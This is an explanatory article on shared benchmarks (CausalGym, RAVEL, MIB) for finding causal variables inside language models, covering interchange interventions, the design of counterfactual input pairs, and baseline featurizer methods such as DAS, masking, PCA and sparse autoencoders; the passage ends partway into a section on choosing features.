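# Shared benchmark suites for localizing causal variables in language models

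## What it means to localize a causal variable, and why common tests were built

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Researchers in the field often guess that a language model must keep track of some quantity to answer a certain kind of question, then look for the part of the model's internal state that holds it. This search is called localization, and the quantity, which is named in a simple model of how the task works, is called a causal variable. For example, a person who adds 17 and 25 on paper carries a one. If a language model adds the same way, some part of its state should stand for the carry, and changing that part should change the answer just as a different carry would.

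Researchers have proposed many methods for finding causal variables, but for years it was hard to tell which worked best, because each paper tended to test its own method in its own way. Shared benchmark suites let researchers compare methods on the same tasks and by the same rules. The main ones are *CausalGym*, by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), *RAVEL*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), and *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025).

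### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model often used in these benchmarks, has 26 layers. At each token position the model holds a vector (2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B), which every layer updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back, so the stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

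The residual stream is a good place to search because, as Arora and colleagues point out, it is a bottleneck. Information from the input must be in the residual stream of at least one token at every layer to reach the output. The information may move from one token to another between layers, so the choice of token matters at each layer.

The choice of coordinates also matters. According to Elhage and colleagues, the stream has no privileged basis. If we rotated the vector, and rotated all the matrices that read and write it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate, such as number 812, to represent the carry and nothing else. The carry may well lie along a direction that isn't aligned with any one coordinate, or in a subspace of several dimensions.

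A site is the place where a researcher intervenes. It is usually one layer and one token position in the residual stream, but sometimes the output of an attention head, a component that moves information between token positions.

### Swapping a whole vector

Before testing a guess about how a network works, a researcher has to write it down as a small explicit algorithm, called the high-level causal model, which names the variables and states how each one follows from the others. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One possible algorithm first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The guess is that the network does this too and holds S in the vector at a certain site.

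Checking the guess takes two inputs. The researcher runs the network on the base input, say (1, 2, 3), and replaces a value during the run. The counterfactual input, say (4, 5, 6), supplies the replacement. On paper, S is 9 for the counterfactual input, and putting it into the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

We then perform the same operation on the network. We run it on (4, 5, 6) and store the vector at the site. Next, we run it on (1, 2, 3) and replace the vector at the site with the stored one before the later layers use it. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching in many papers. If the network now outputs 12, it has behaved as the algorithm predicts. An output of 6 would mean the swap had no effect, and an output of 15 would mean the site also held z.

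If the two outputs agree for all pairs of inputs, and z passes the same kind of test at its own site, the algorithm is a correct summary of the network. Agreement on all pairs is rare in large networks, so researchers report the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

It is better to take the replacement from a real run than to write zeros or noise into the site because, as Huang and colleagues note, most values that one could write there never arise for any input. If such a value breaks the output, that may only mean that the network is in a state it never otherwise reaches.

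### Swapping only a feature

A whole vector usually holds more than one variable, so swapping all of it changes too much. Swapping single coordinates often fails too. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a very small network. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. The obvious causal model has one variable for each input, but the rotation mixes the inputs, so neither hidden value equals either one.

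The remedy is to change coordinates before swapping. A featurizer F maps an activation vector to new coordinates, and its inverse F⁻¹ maps back. A feature Π is a subset of the new coordinates. If h_b and h_c are the activation vectors at the site in the base and counterfactual runs, the intervention computes F(h_b) and F(h_c), replaces the Π coordinates of F(h_b) with those of F(h_c), and applies F⁻¹. The model then continues the base run with the resulting vector at that site.

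If F is a rotation, all of this shrinks to one line:

h_b + P(h_c − h_b)

Here P is the projection onto the subspace that belongs to Π. *ReFT* (2024), which adapts the operation for fine-tuning models, uses the same formula with P written as RᵀR, where R is a matrix with orthonormal rows, one for each dimension of the subspace. R maps the difference to its coordinates in the subspace, and Rᵀ maps those coordinates back to a full-dimensional vector. The part of h_b orthogonal to the subspace doesn't change. If the subspace is the entire space, the result is h_c, which is the same as the whole-vector swap that the benchmarks use as their full-vector baseline.

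Not every featurizer fits the one-line formula. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, is not linear, and its F⁻¹ recovers the original activations only approximately. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger the recovery error, the less faithful the method is to the model.

In the small network, the first input lies along the direction (cos 20°, sin 20°), or about (0.94, 0.34). Below is the network's final sum for three ways of trying to swap the first input. For both pairs, the causal model predicts "true" because the first input becomes 1 and the second is already 1.

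| Base input | Counterfactual input | Swap the first hidden value | Swap the whole vector | Swap along the rotated direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | −0.26, false | 0.08, true | 0.08, true |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.08, true | −0.52, false | 0.08, true |

Only swapping along the rotated direction gets both pairs right. Swapping the whole vector gets the first pair right and swapping the single hidden value gets the second right, so each would look perfect if tested only on the pair it gets right. Even in a network with two hidden values, then, the choice of input pairs can decide which method looks good.

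### The carry in 17 + 25

Mueller and colleagues use two-digit addition to illustrate the procedure for a language model. Their high-level causal model splits each number into tens and units. The variable "carry" is 1 if the units add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer comes from the units alone, and the digits before it are the sum of the tens and the carry.

Suppose the base input is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual input is 30 + 47. In the base input, the units give 7 + 5 = 12, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 1. The tens come to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. In the counterfactual input, the units give 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 77. If we change the carry in the base calculation to 0 and leave everything else the same, the tens come to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the last digit is still 2, so the expected output is 32.

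This pair is useful because 32 is not the right answer to either prompt, so the model is unlikely to produce it by ignoring the swap or copying the counterfactual answer.

The researcher picks a site in the language model, for instance the residual stream at the token of the second number in some layer, and stores the vector there while the model processes 30 + 47. Then the model processes 17 + 25, and the researcher replaces the feature that supposedly holds the carry with its value from the stored vector. An output of 32, the sum without the carry, is evidence that the feature holds the carry. If the output stays at 42, the swap has not changed the carry. If it is 77, the feature probably holds the entire answer. An output of 37 would suggest that the last digit came along with the carry. One pair is weak evidence, so the benchmark repeats the test over many pairs.

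The carry is a guess about how the model adds, and the model may not have one. Mueller and colleagues found at best weak evidence for one in the models they tried.

### Why a classifier is not enough

It takes less compute to train a classifier, or probe, to read the variable off the activations, but this shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Geiger and colleagues (2021) describe a network that computes i + j, i + j + k and k from its three inputs and passes only the second value on to the output. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first value, yet overwriting that value does not change the output. Trained networks show the same gap. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that probes did about equally well whether or not the task required the property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues,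 2026) analyzed a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped about 6%. The difference was smaller on held-out statements, at 12% against 8.5%.

### Why researchers wanted common tests

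Interventions settle whether a model uses some information at a site, but they do not by themselves make results comparable across papers. Two papers by largely the same researchers show this. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues studied how BERT, an older transformer, handled inferences with words like "every" and "no". They swapped whole vectors at many token positions in 11 layers, and computed success rates from interventions that involved a change in the output label. In 2023, they introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace from interventions with known expected outputs. They tested it on a small network for equality puzzles and on BERT with a different inference task. In BERT, they intervened at only one token position. They reported IIA on the training data, taking the best of three runs. Each setup is reasonable for its purpose, but the two sets of numbers cannot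 be compared directly.

All three groups of benchmark builders complained about this. Arora and colleagues wrote that new methods had "only been evaluated on one-off datasets". Huang and colleagues wrote that methods with featurizers "have not been benchmarked", and Mueller and colleagues objected to "ad hoc evaluations" whose metrics might not generalize.

A common test also requires a common format for the answers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) showed in *Causal Abstraction* that activation patching, learned masks, sparse autoencoders and DAS can all be described in the same language. Each method's answer can therefore be expressed as a site, a featurizer and a feature, and the benchmark can run the same intervention on every answer.

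For *CausalGym*, Arora and colleagues at Stanford built 29 tasks, nearly all from an existing collection of English grammar tests. They used the tasks to compare seven ways of finding a single direction in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In a typical task, the researcher replaces the feature for "author" with the one for "authors" and measures how far the model's prediction shifts from "is" to "are".

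*RAVEL*, built by Huang and colleagues, covers entities with several attributes, such as cities, verbs and Nobel laureates. Copying a good feature for a city's continent from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should change the model's answer from "Europe" to "Asia", but the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

*MIB* has 23 authors from about a dozen institutions. Its causal-variable track covers addition, two sets of multiple-choice questions, sentences with an indirect object, and part of RAVEL. Mueller and colleagues set up a public leaderboard with a private test set so that others can submit new methods. A separate track compares methods for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that together perform a task.

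Some of the people who built these suites also invented DAS. Potts worked on CausalGym and RAVEL, and Geiger on RAVEL and MIB. This overlap is a reason to look closely at how the suites treat other methods, though it does not make the suites biased.

Uptake of MIB has been modest. Only one team, with two methods, entered the causal-variable track of the BlackboxNLP workshop's MIB competition, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Since then, *From Directions to Regions* (2026) and *PLOT* (2026) have used MIB's multiple-choice task to test new methods. Interest in common standards also continues, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a unified framework for evaluating claims across the whole field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

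Anyone who builds such a suite has to choose the input pairs, methods, scoring, sites and data splits. The pairs determine which wrong explanations the test can catch. The main issue with the methods is how much help each one gets, since some learn from the expected outputs and others never see them. Scoring can count exact answers, as RAVEL and most of MIB do, or measure shifts in probability, as CausalGym does. The choice of sites matters because even an excellent featurizer will fail at a token that does not hold the variable. The splits determine whether a feature found on some cities or prompts also has to work on new ones.

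## Tasks and counterfactual input pairs

Given a high-level causal model, a researcher can mechanically compute the expected output for any pair of inputs. Choosing the pairs is harder, because many pairs have the same expected output for two different variables, so a feature that encodes the wrong variable would still pass the test.

### The multiple-choice task

MIB's simplest task, MCQA (multiple-choice question answering), consists of questions about the colors of objects. The prompt states the answer before the question, as in "A box is brown. What color is a box?" Four colors follow, each with a letter in front, and the model has to produce the right letter. Mueller and colleagues made the questions easy so they could study how a model answers in this format, apart from whether it knows the subject.

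The two variables in the causal model are the position of the correct option (1 to 4) and the answer token, which is the letter at that position in the prompt. The hypothesis is only that the language model represents the position and then uses it to fetch the letter. The causal model finds the position with a lookup table, so it does not describe how the language model works out which color is right.

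In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) give an example that distinguishes the two variables. The base prompt is about the color of coconuts. Its options are labeled X, C, P and A, and brown is the second, so the answer is "C". The counterfactual prompt's options are labeled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct, so the answer is "D".

If we swap the position, the causal model outputs the fourth option letter in the base prompt, which is "A". If we swap the answer token, the output should be "D", even though no option in the base prompt has that letter. If the intervention has no effect, the model will still answer "C". Each explanation corresponds to a different letter, so a single answer helps us distinguish between them.

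This works only because both the letters and the position differ between the two prompts. Here is what happens to the same base prompt if we change less:

| Counterfactual prompt | Its own answer | Expected after swapping the position | Expected after swapping the answer token | If the swap has no effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position changed: X, C, P, A, fourth correct | A | A | A | C |
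| Letters changed: K, B, Q, D, second correct | B | C | B | C |
| Both changed: K, B, Q, D, fourth correct | D | A | D | C |

When only the position changes, both variables predict "A", which is also the answer to the counterfactual prompt. A feature for the position passes, but so does a feature for the letter, and so does the crude method of copying the model's entire state at a late site. When only the letters change, copying a feature for the position should not change the answer. This rules out a feature that also carries the letter, because the model would then answer "B", but a feature that has no effect would still get a perfect score.

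MIB uses all three kinds of pair and averages over them. Muratore and Mathis broke the scores down for the position variable at one site in Gemma-2-2B. DAS and two variants of their own method all scored 100% on the pairs that change only the position, so those pairs could not distinguish the methods. On the pairs that change both, they scored between 79% and 86%.

Even when both change, the two variables can predict the same letter by accident. For example, both would predict "A" again if the fourth letter of the counterfactual prompt happened to be an A. Muratore and Mathis removed such cases from the test pairs, which left 44 pairs, and looked at what the model answered. With DAS, the model gave the letter predicted by the position 77% of the time and the counterfactual prompt's own letter 5% of the time. With the whole vector replaced, the figures were 45% and 14%. Replacing the whole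 vector evidently changes the position in many cases, but it also disturbs other things.

### Why random pairs are not enough

Suppose a researcher left the letters unchanged and drew pairs of ordinary questions whose options are always labeled A, B, C and D. The first option would always be A and the second always B, so the predicted output would be the same for position and letter in every pair, and adding more pairs would not help tell them apart. If the correct answers were spread evenly over the four positions, the expected output would not change at all in a quarter of the pairs.

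We can state the requirement exactly. Let H(b) be the output of the causal model on the base input b, and let H_X(b, c) be its output on b when the variable X takes its value from the counterfactual input c. A pair separates X from another variable Y only if

H_X(b, c) ≠ H_Y(b, c)

and it shows that the feature for X does anything at all only if

H_X(b, c) ≠ H(b).

Pairs that change only the position meet the second condition but not the first. For the position variable, pairs that change only the letters meet the first but not the second. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling "can undersample or exclude crucial settings", and the ordinary A-to-D format is about as clear a case as one could ask for. (For training a method, Muratore and Mathis found that it matters little which counterfactual goes with which base.)

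MIB fixes the pairs in advance so that every method is tested on the same ones. The MCQA dataset has only 260 questions, 110 of them for training. It contains nine counterfactual versions of each question. Some replace the object or its color, and some use digits as labels, but the causal-variable track uses only the three kinds in the table.

The same causal model also serves for ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of real grade-school science questions. One question asks how a tiger gets its stripes, and the right answer, "from its parents", is option D. In the counterfactual that changes both the option letters and the position of the right answer, the letters are D, H, M and E and the right answer comes second. Swapping in the counterfactual position should therefore give "B", and swapping in the counterfactual answer token should give "H". Finding the right option takes some biology,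 but the causal model does not represent that step, so it needs no revision. MIB's causal-variable track uses only the Easy part of ARC.

### Pairs for the carry

In two-digit addition, the competing explanations are that a feature holds the carry, a digit of the answer, or the whole answer. MIB uses equal numbers of two kinds of counterfactual input pairs.

For half of the pairs, the counterfactual is another sum chosen at random. Of the 100 possible combinations of two units digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so two random sums differ in the carry about half the time (2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495). When they differ, the expected output is ten more or ten less than the base answer; otherwise it is the base answer itself. The earlier example, 17 + 25 with 30 + 47, is one of these random pairs.

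Mueller and colleagues designed the other half specially for the carry. In these pairs, the carry changes and the tens digits of the two numbers stay the same. They write in the main text that the special counterfactuals "do not change the carry-the-one variable", but this is almost certainly a slip. In their own example, 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, the carry changes from 1 (7 + 5 = 12) to 0 (1 + 1 = 2). They also write that these pairs always require a change in the output, which could not happen if the carry stayed the same. In the appendix, they describe pairs that introduce a carry where the base has none and remove it where the base has one, as in 27 + 64 with 21 + 60.

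The special pairs have a weakness of their own, which we can see by working out the expected outputs:

| Base | Counterfactual | Expected after swapping the carry | Counterfactual answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 | 82 | 82 |
| 27 + 64 = 91 | 21 + 60 | 81 | 81 |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 | 32 | 77 |

In both special pairs, the expected output is the answer to the counterfactual sum. The designers kept the tens digits and the last digit of the answer fixed so that the swap would have fewer side effects. But as a result, a feature that holds the entire answer also passes. Multiple-choice pairs that change only the position have the same problem.

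On the special pairs, DAS seemed to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token. Mueller and colleagues think it more likely found the tens digit of the answer, which in these pairs changes exactly when the carry does. On random pairs they report "a total failure", which is one reason to doubt that the model has a carry variable at all.

By this count, only about a quarter of MIB's addition pairs both require a change and separate the carry from the answer. These are the random pairs with different carries. The special pairs require a change but don't separate the carry from the answer. The remaining random pairs would expose a feature that copies the answer, but not one that does nothing.

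### Minimal pairs in CausalGym

CausalGym consists entirely of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences with only one small difference, such as "author" versus "authors", that calls for a different next word. The expected output is the word that fits the counterfactual sentence, so nobody has to write out a causal model with several variables.

Minimal pairs are good for finding where a model keeps a distinction, because there is little doubt about what differs between the two inputs. But when the inputs differ only in grammatical number, swapping everything at a site should have the same result as swapping only the number, so the pairs cannot show that a feature holds the number and nothing else. This matters less in CausalGym than it would in MIB, because CausalGym compares methods that each change a single direction in the activations and therefore cannot copy everything at a site.

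### Names and positions in a sentence

MIB's other language task is indirect object identification, or IOI. In a sentence like "After Nick and John had lunch, Nick offered a nail to", the next word should be "John". Nick is the subject and John is the indirect object. A model can get this right by avoiding the name that appears twice.

Unlike the other tasks, IOI comes with a causal model that earlier researchers had partly worked out for a particular language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang and colleagues found four attention heads in GPT-2 Small that make the subject's name less likely as the next word. According to Mueller and colleagues, these heads carry two signals, the subject's name and whether it came first or second in the opening clause. Wang and colleagues did not try to separate these signals within the heads, so MIB sets this as the task.

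The prediction is a number. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the causal model predicts the indirect object's logit minus the subject's:

difference = 0.048 + 2.005 P + 0.768 T

P is 1 if the intervention leaves the subject's position as it was in the base sentence and −1 if it reverses it. T is defined the same way for the name. Mueller and colleagues got the coefficients by changing the output of all four heads in GPT-2 Small and fitting a line to the results. The causal model is therefore based partly on measurements, whereas the rule for the carry comes from arithmetic.

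With no intervention, the predicted difference is 0.048 + 2.005 + 0.768 = 2.82, clearly in favor of John. MIB uses three counterfactuals for each sentence. For the sentence about Nick and John, they work out as follows:

| Counterfactual sentence | Subject | Subject's position | Expected after swapping the position | Expected after swapping the name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After John and Nick …, Nick offered | Nick | second | −1.19 | 2.82 |
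| After Nick and John …, John offered | John | second | −1.19 | 1.29 |
| After John and Nick …, John offered | John | first | 2.82 | 1.29 |

The design is the same as in the multiple-choice task, with one counterfactual for each variable and one for both. Mueller and colleagues seem to have swapped the descriptions of two of them in their appendix. They describe the second row's counterfactual as changing only the name and the third row's as changing both, but the sentences they print show the opposite. This should not affect the scores as long as the evaluation takes the name and position from the sentences themselves, since the three counterfactuals cover the same three cases either way.

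Swapping the name lowers the logit difference from 2.82 to 1.29. This is still positive, so the model should still answer "John", and a test that checked only the answer would miss this variable completely. When Muratore and Mathis scored the task that way, an intervention that changed nothing got 100% for the name variable and 33% for the position variable. MIB compares the logit differences instead.

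### RAVEL's entities and attributes

For RAVEL, which tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity from the others, Huang and colleagues collected 6,828 entities of five types:

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
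| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | biological category, color, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

A prompt template is text with a gap for the entity. Some templates are plain sentences, and others are JSON fragments, such as a record that lists a city and stops where the continent should be. Some begin with a solved example ("Toronto is in Canada").

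The attributes involve different kinds of knowledge. A verb's past tense is grammar, and an object's usual color is common sense. Gender bias, however, is not a fact about an occupation. Its prompts stop where a pronoun would come, as in "The nurse left early because", and Huang and colleagues checked that the model chose pronouns consistently across prompts.

The number of possible values varies a lot too. The cities span 158 countries but only 6 continents, and an object's texture is either soft or hard. Each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense, so two random verbs always differ in past tense. Two random cities, however, are often on the same continent, in which case swapping the continent between them should change nothing.

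### How RAVEL builds a test

Each test in RAVEL consists of a base prompt, a counterfactual prompt, a target attribute and a label. The target attribute is what the feature is supposed to hold, and the label is the output the model should give after the feature's value in the base prompt is swapped for its value in the counterfactual prompt. If the base prompt is about attribute A of entity E and the counterfactual prompt mentions entity E′, the label is the value of A for E′ when A is the target attribute. When the target is a different attribute, the label is the value of A for E, which is what the model would have answered without the swap.

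With Paris and Tokyo, this gives:

| Base prompt | Counterfactual prompt | Target attribute | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in the continent of | Tokyo is a large city | continent | Asia |
| People in Paris speak | Tokyo is a large city | continent | French |
| Paris is in the continent of | Tokyo is a large city | language | Europe |
| People in Paris speak | Tokyo is a large city | language | Japanese |

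In MCQA, a good pair is enough to separate the variables, because the position and the answer token predict different letters. In RAVEL, separating them also depends on the question in the base prompt. Paris and Tokyo differ in continent and in language, so a feature that holds both attributes gives the right answer in the first and last rows. It fails in the two middle rows, where the model would answer "Japanese" and "Asia". Without those rows, copying everything about Tokyo would give the right answer every time.

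The base prompt is always an attribute prompt, which leads the model to output an attribute. The counterfactual prompt is either another attribute prompt or a neutral sentence from Wikipedia that mentions the entity without leading up to any attribute. If the counterfactual prompt is about the language of Tokyo, the model may already be computing "Japanese" as its next output, and a method could pick up this upcoming output instead of the stored fact. Neutral sentences guard against this mistake because they don't prompt for an attribute. If the swap still works with a neutral sentence, the feature probably holds something that the model retrieves whenever it processes the city's name.

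Real sentences are messier than "Tokyo is a large city", though. Muratore and Mathis quote one from MIB's version of the data, "Spartak Trnava won 3–1 on aggregate", in which the Slovak city of Trnava appears only in the name of a football club. It's not obvious that a model should represent the city's language at that point.

### Attributes that depend on each other

Huang and colleagues deliberately chose attributes that are related to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its time zone makes the country easy to guess but does not determine it. Latitude and longitude are largely unrelated, but both are numbers, so the model has the same set of possible answers for each.

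Labels can look strange when one attribute determines another. In the Paris and Tokyo example, if the target attribute is the country and the base prompt is about the continent, the label is "Europe". The feature should therefore turn Paris into a Japanese city that is still in Europe. This makes sense if the model stores the country and the continent as separate facts. But if the model infers the continent from the country, a perfect feature for the country will also change the continent, and RAVEL will count that as an error.

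Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be separable in a given model, and they treat evidence of this as a finding about how the model organizes its knowledge. In Llama2-7B, an older Meta model, none of the five supervised methods could cleanly separate country from language or latitude from longitude, though they could separate language from continent. The result for latitude and longitude is surprising because they were the least correlated of the pairs that the designers singled out. Perhaps they are hard to separate because both answers are numbers, or because the model stores a city's location as a single variable.

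MIB uses only the cities from RAVEL, with country, continent and language as the attributes. Mueller and colleagues write out the causal model that RAVEL leaves implicit. It has one variable for each of the three attributes and one for which attribute the prompt is about, and it outputs the value of that attribute. Half of the counterfactual prompts are about a different attribute from the base prompt, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences. Half of the base prompts are about the target attribute, to balance tests where the output should change with tests where it should not.

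This selection drops latitude and longitude but keeps country and language, which were also hard to separate. It also keeps continent, so MIB still faces the question of what should happen to Paris's continent when its country is changed to Japan. Mueller and colleagues found that country was harder to isolate than the other two attributes with all five methods they tried, and that in Gemma-2-2B it was harder to isolate on the Wikipedia sentences than on the attribute prompts.

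### Which models can do which tasks

It makes little sense to look for the carry in a model that can't add. Mueller and colleagues tested four models of very different sizes, without giving them solved examples, and found these accuracies (in percent):

| Model | MCQA | ARC (Easy) | Addition | City attributes | IOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 93 | 96 | 66.5 | 71 |
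| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 79 | 65 | 70.5 | 83 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 100 | 73 | 37 | – | 99 |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 3 | 0 | – | 92 |

GPT-2 Small can do only the IOI task. It is also the only model with IOI baselines in this track of MIB, because those baselines rely on the four heads that Wang and colleagues identified. MIB reports MCQA results for the three other models, but results on ARC, addition and the city attributes for only Llama and Gemma.

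Arad and colleagues write that MIB focuses on combinations of model and task with an accuracy of at least 75%, but the causal-variable results include addition with Gemma, at 65%, and the city attributes with both models, at 66.5% and 70.5%. City accuracy is low partly because the dataset has so many cities, some of them obscure. For their own tests on Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept only the entities and templates that the model handled best, including 800 of the 3,552 cities, and so reached accuracies between 94% and 97% for every entity type.

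The addition task also differs between models because they tokenize numbers differently. Llama and GPT-2 treat a number like 92 as a single token, so Llama produces the whole answer in one step. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits, so they have to produce the 9 before the 2. In these two models, an intervention on the carry should change the first digit of a two-digit answer but not the second.

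A model must also be able to answer the counterfactual prompts, but some models do much worse when random letters replace A to D. Qwen and Gemma both score 100% on ordinary MCQA questions. With random letters, Qwen scores 52% and Gemma 70%, and when the position changes as well, they score 60% and 74%. On ARC, Qwen falls from 73% to 26% with random letters and 22% with both changes, while Llama still scores 86% and 85%.

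MIB discards pairs that the model answers wrongly, so weaker models lose many of their most informative pairs. With Gemma, Muratore and Mathis could use all 50 questions in the public MCQA test set when only the position changed, but only 37 when the letters changed too.

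## The baseline methods and what each is given

The benchmarks test every method on the same fixed pairs, but the methods have little in common. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a century-old way of compressing data. Sparse autoencoders split activations into parts without targeting a particular task, and the linear probe in RAVEL comes from research on erasing information from models. Among the baselines, only DAS and the learned masks (DBM) were designed to train on interventions, which the benchmarks also use to evaluate methods.

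### One interface for all of them

The benchmarks can still compare these methods because they all return a site, a featurizer F with its inverse F⁻¹, and a feature Π. For the MIB competition, Arad and colleagues asked teams to upload only a featurizer and a location. Entries that used nonlinear methods did considerably better, but such flexible methods may create the effects they are meant to detect.

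DAS and the other baselines must be given a site. *PLOT*, which proposes an automatic search for sites, describes DAS as powerful "once a site has been proposed". RAVEL and MIB run each method at every candidate site.

The interface also doesn't specify what information a method gets before the test. Some methods get only activations, while others also get attribute labels, such as that Paris is in Europe. The most useful information is the expected output of an intervention, such as that the model should answer "Asia" when the continent value is taken from Tokyo. A method that trains on expected outputs is trained on the same kind of question it is tested on.

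### Swapping the full vector

The full-vector baseline simply replaces h_b with h_c. There is nothing to learn, so it needs no supervision.

Copying the whole vector shows how accurate an intervention can be when only the site is chosen. For the answer token in MCQA, copying it at the best layer gives the expected letter every time in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, according to the MIB results that Muratore and Mathis reprint. A learned feature can at most match that accuracy with fewer coordinates.

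Muratore and Mathis also ran a control that swaps a random subspace with as many dimensions as DAS uses at the same site. For the position variable in MCQA, it scored 33% in all three models. The same share of pairs change only the letters, and their expected output is the base answer, so swapping a random subspace did about as much as swapping nothing. The number of dimensions alone therefore doesn't explain how well DAS does there.

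### Learning which coordinates to swap

DBM keeps the original coordinates and learns which of them to swap. Llama2-7B, the model in RAVEL's experiments, has 4,096 coordinates at each site, so there are 2^4096 possible subsets and no hope of trying them all. DBM therefore replaces each yes-or-no choice with a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1, which makes it possible to use gradient descent. During training, the vector at the site is

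(1 − g) ∘ h_b + g ∘ h_c, with g = σ(m/T)

Here m holds one trainable number per coordinate, σ is the sigmoid function (which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1), and ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A gate of 0 keeps the base value, a gate of 1 replaces it with the counterfactual value, and a gate in between mixes the two.

Lowering the temperature T gradually pushes each gate toward 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues start at T = 0.01 and go down to 0.0000001. If a coordinate's m is 0.001, its gate starts at σ(0.1), or about 0.52, and ends at σ(10,000), which is effectively 1. If m is −0.001, the gate starts at about 0.48 and ends at effectively 0. After training, the feature consists of the coordinates whose gates are close to 1.

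The loss in RAVEL is

L = CE(output after the swap, expected output) + λ‖m‖₁

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the expected output a high probability. The second term, weighted by λ, is meant to keep the feature small. As printed, it pulls m toward zero, which leaves a gate half open during training. Presumably the intention was to penalize open gates. The language model's own weights don't change. DBM is therefore supervised by the expected output under intervention. The same is true in MIB, where DBM stands for "desiderata-based masking".

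DBM can only select among the existing coordinates, so it could not have isolated either input in the small network with rotated inputs.

### New coordinates from PCA and sparse autoencoders

PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions form the columns of an orthogonal matrix Q. The featurizer is F(h) = Qᵀh, and its inverse is F⁻¹(z) = Qz. PCA needs only a set of activations, but its components are not guaranteed to match attributes. For example, the largest variation among prompts about cities may reflect the style of the prompt or how well known the city is.

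The sparse autoencoder in RAVEL, which has more features than the activation has coordinates, computes

f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero, f is the list of features, and ĥ is the reconstructed activation. Training adjusts the W's and b's, without using labels, to make ‖h − ĥ‖₂ + ‖f‖₁ small over many activations. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second encourages the SAE to use few features.

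With PCA, going to the new coordinates and back returns the original vector, up to rounding error, because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The same holds for any other rotation, including the one in DAS. An SAE's inverse is inexact because ReLU sets negative values to zero, so different activations can produce the same features, and because training trades some reconstruction accuracy for sparsity.

We can work out what this does to an intervention. Let e_b = h_b − ĥ_b be the part of the base activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and let d_i be the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction. After swapping the features in Π, the vector at the site is

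h_b − e_b + Σ (f_i(h_c) − f_i(h_b)) d_i

where the sum runs over the features in Π. Even if Π is empty, the base run loses e_b. If e_b contains something the model needs, the output may change although the method has swapped nothing. At the other extreme, swapping every feature gives ĥ_c, not h_c, so an SAE cannot exactly reproduce the full-vector baseline either.

One remedy is to add e_b back after the swap. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite for comparing sparse autoencoders that includes a version of RAVEL, does this in some of its other tests. In its RAVEL test, adding e_b back often lowered the overall score by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the suite leaves it out. Perhaps e_b contains facts about the base city that the SAE missed, in which case adding it back would restore some information about Paris after the swap to Tokyo. If so, the inexact inverse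 sometimes helps the SAE's score by discarding information about the base city that the method never identified.

### Choosing features for PCA and SAEs

PCA and SAEs supply coordinates without identifying what each one represents. The two suites use very different methods to determine which of an SAE's 16,384 features encode the continent.

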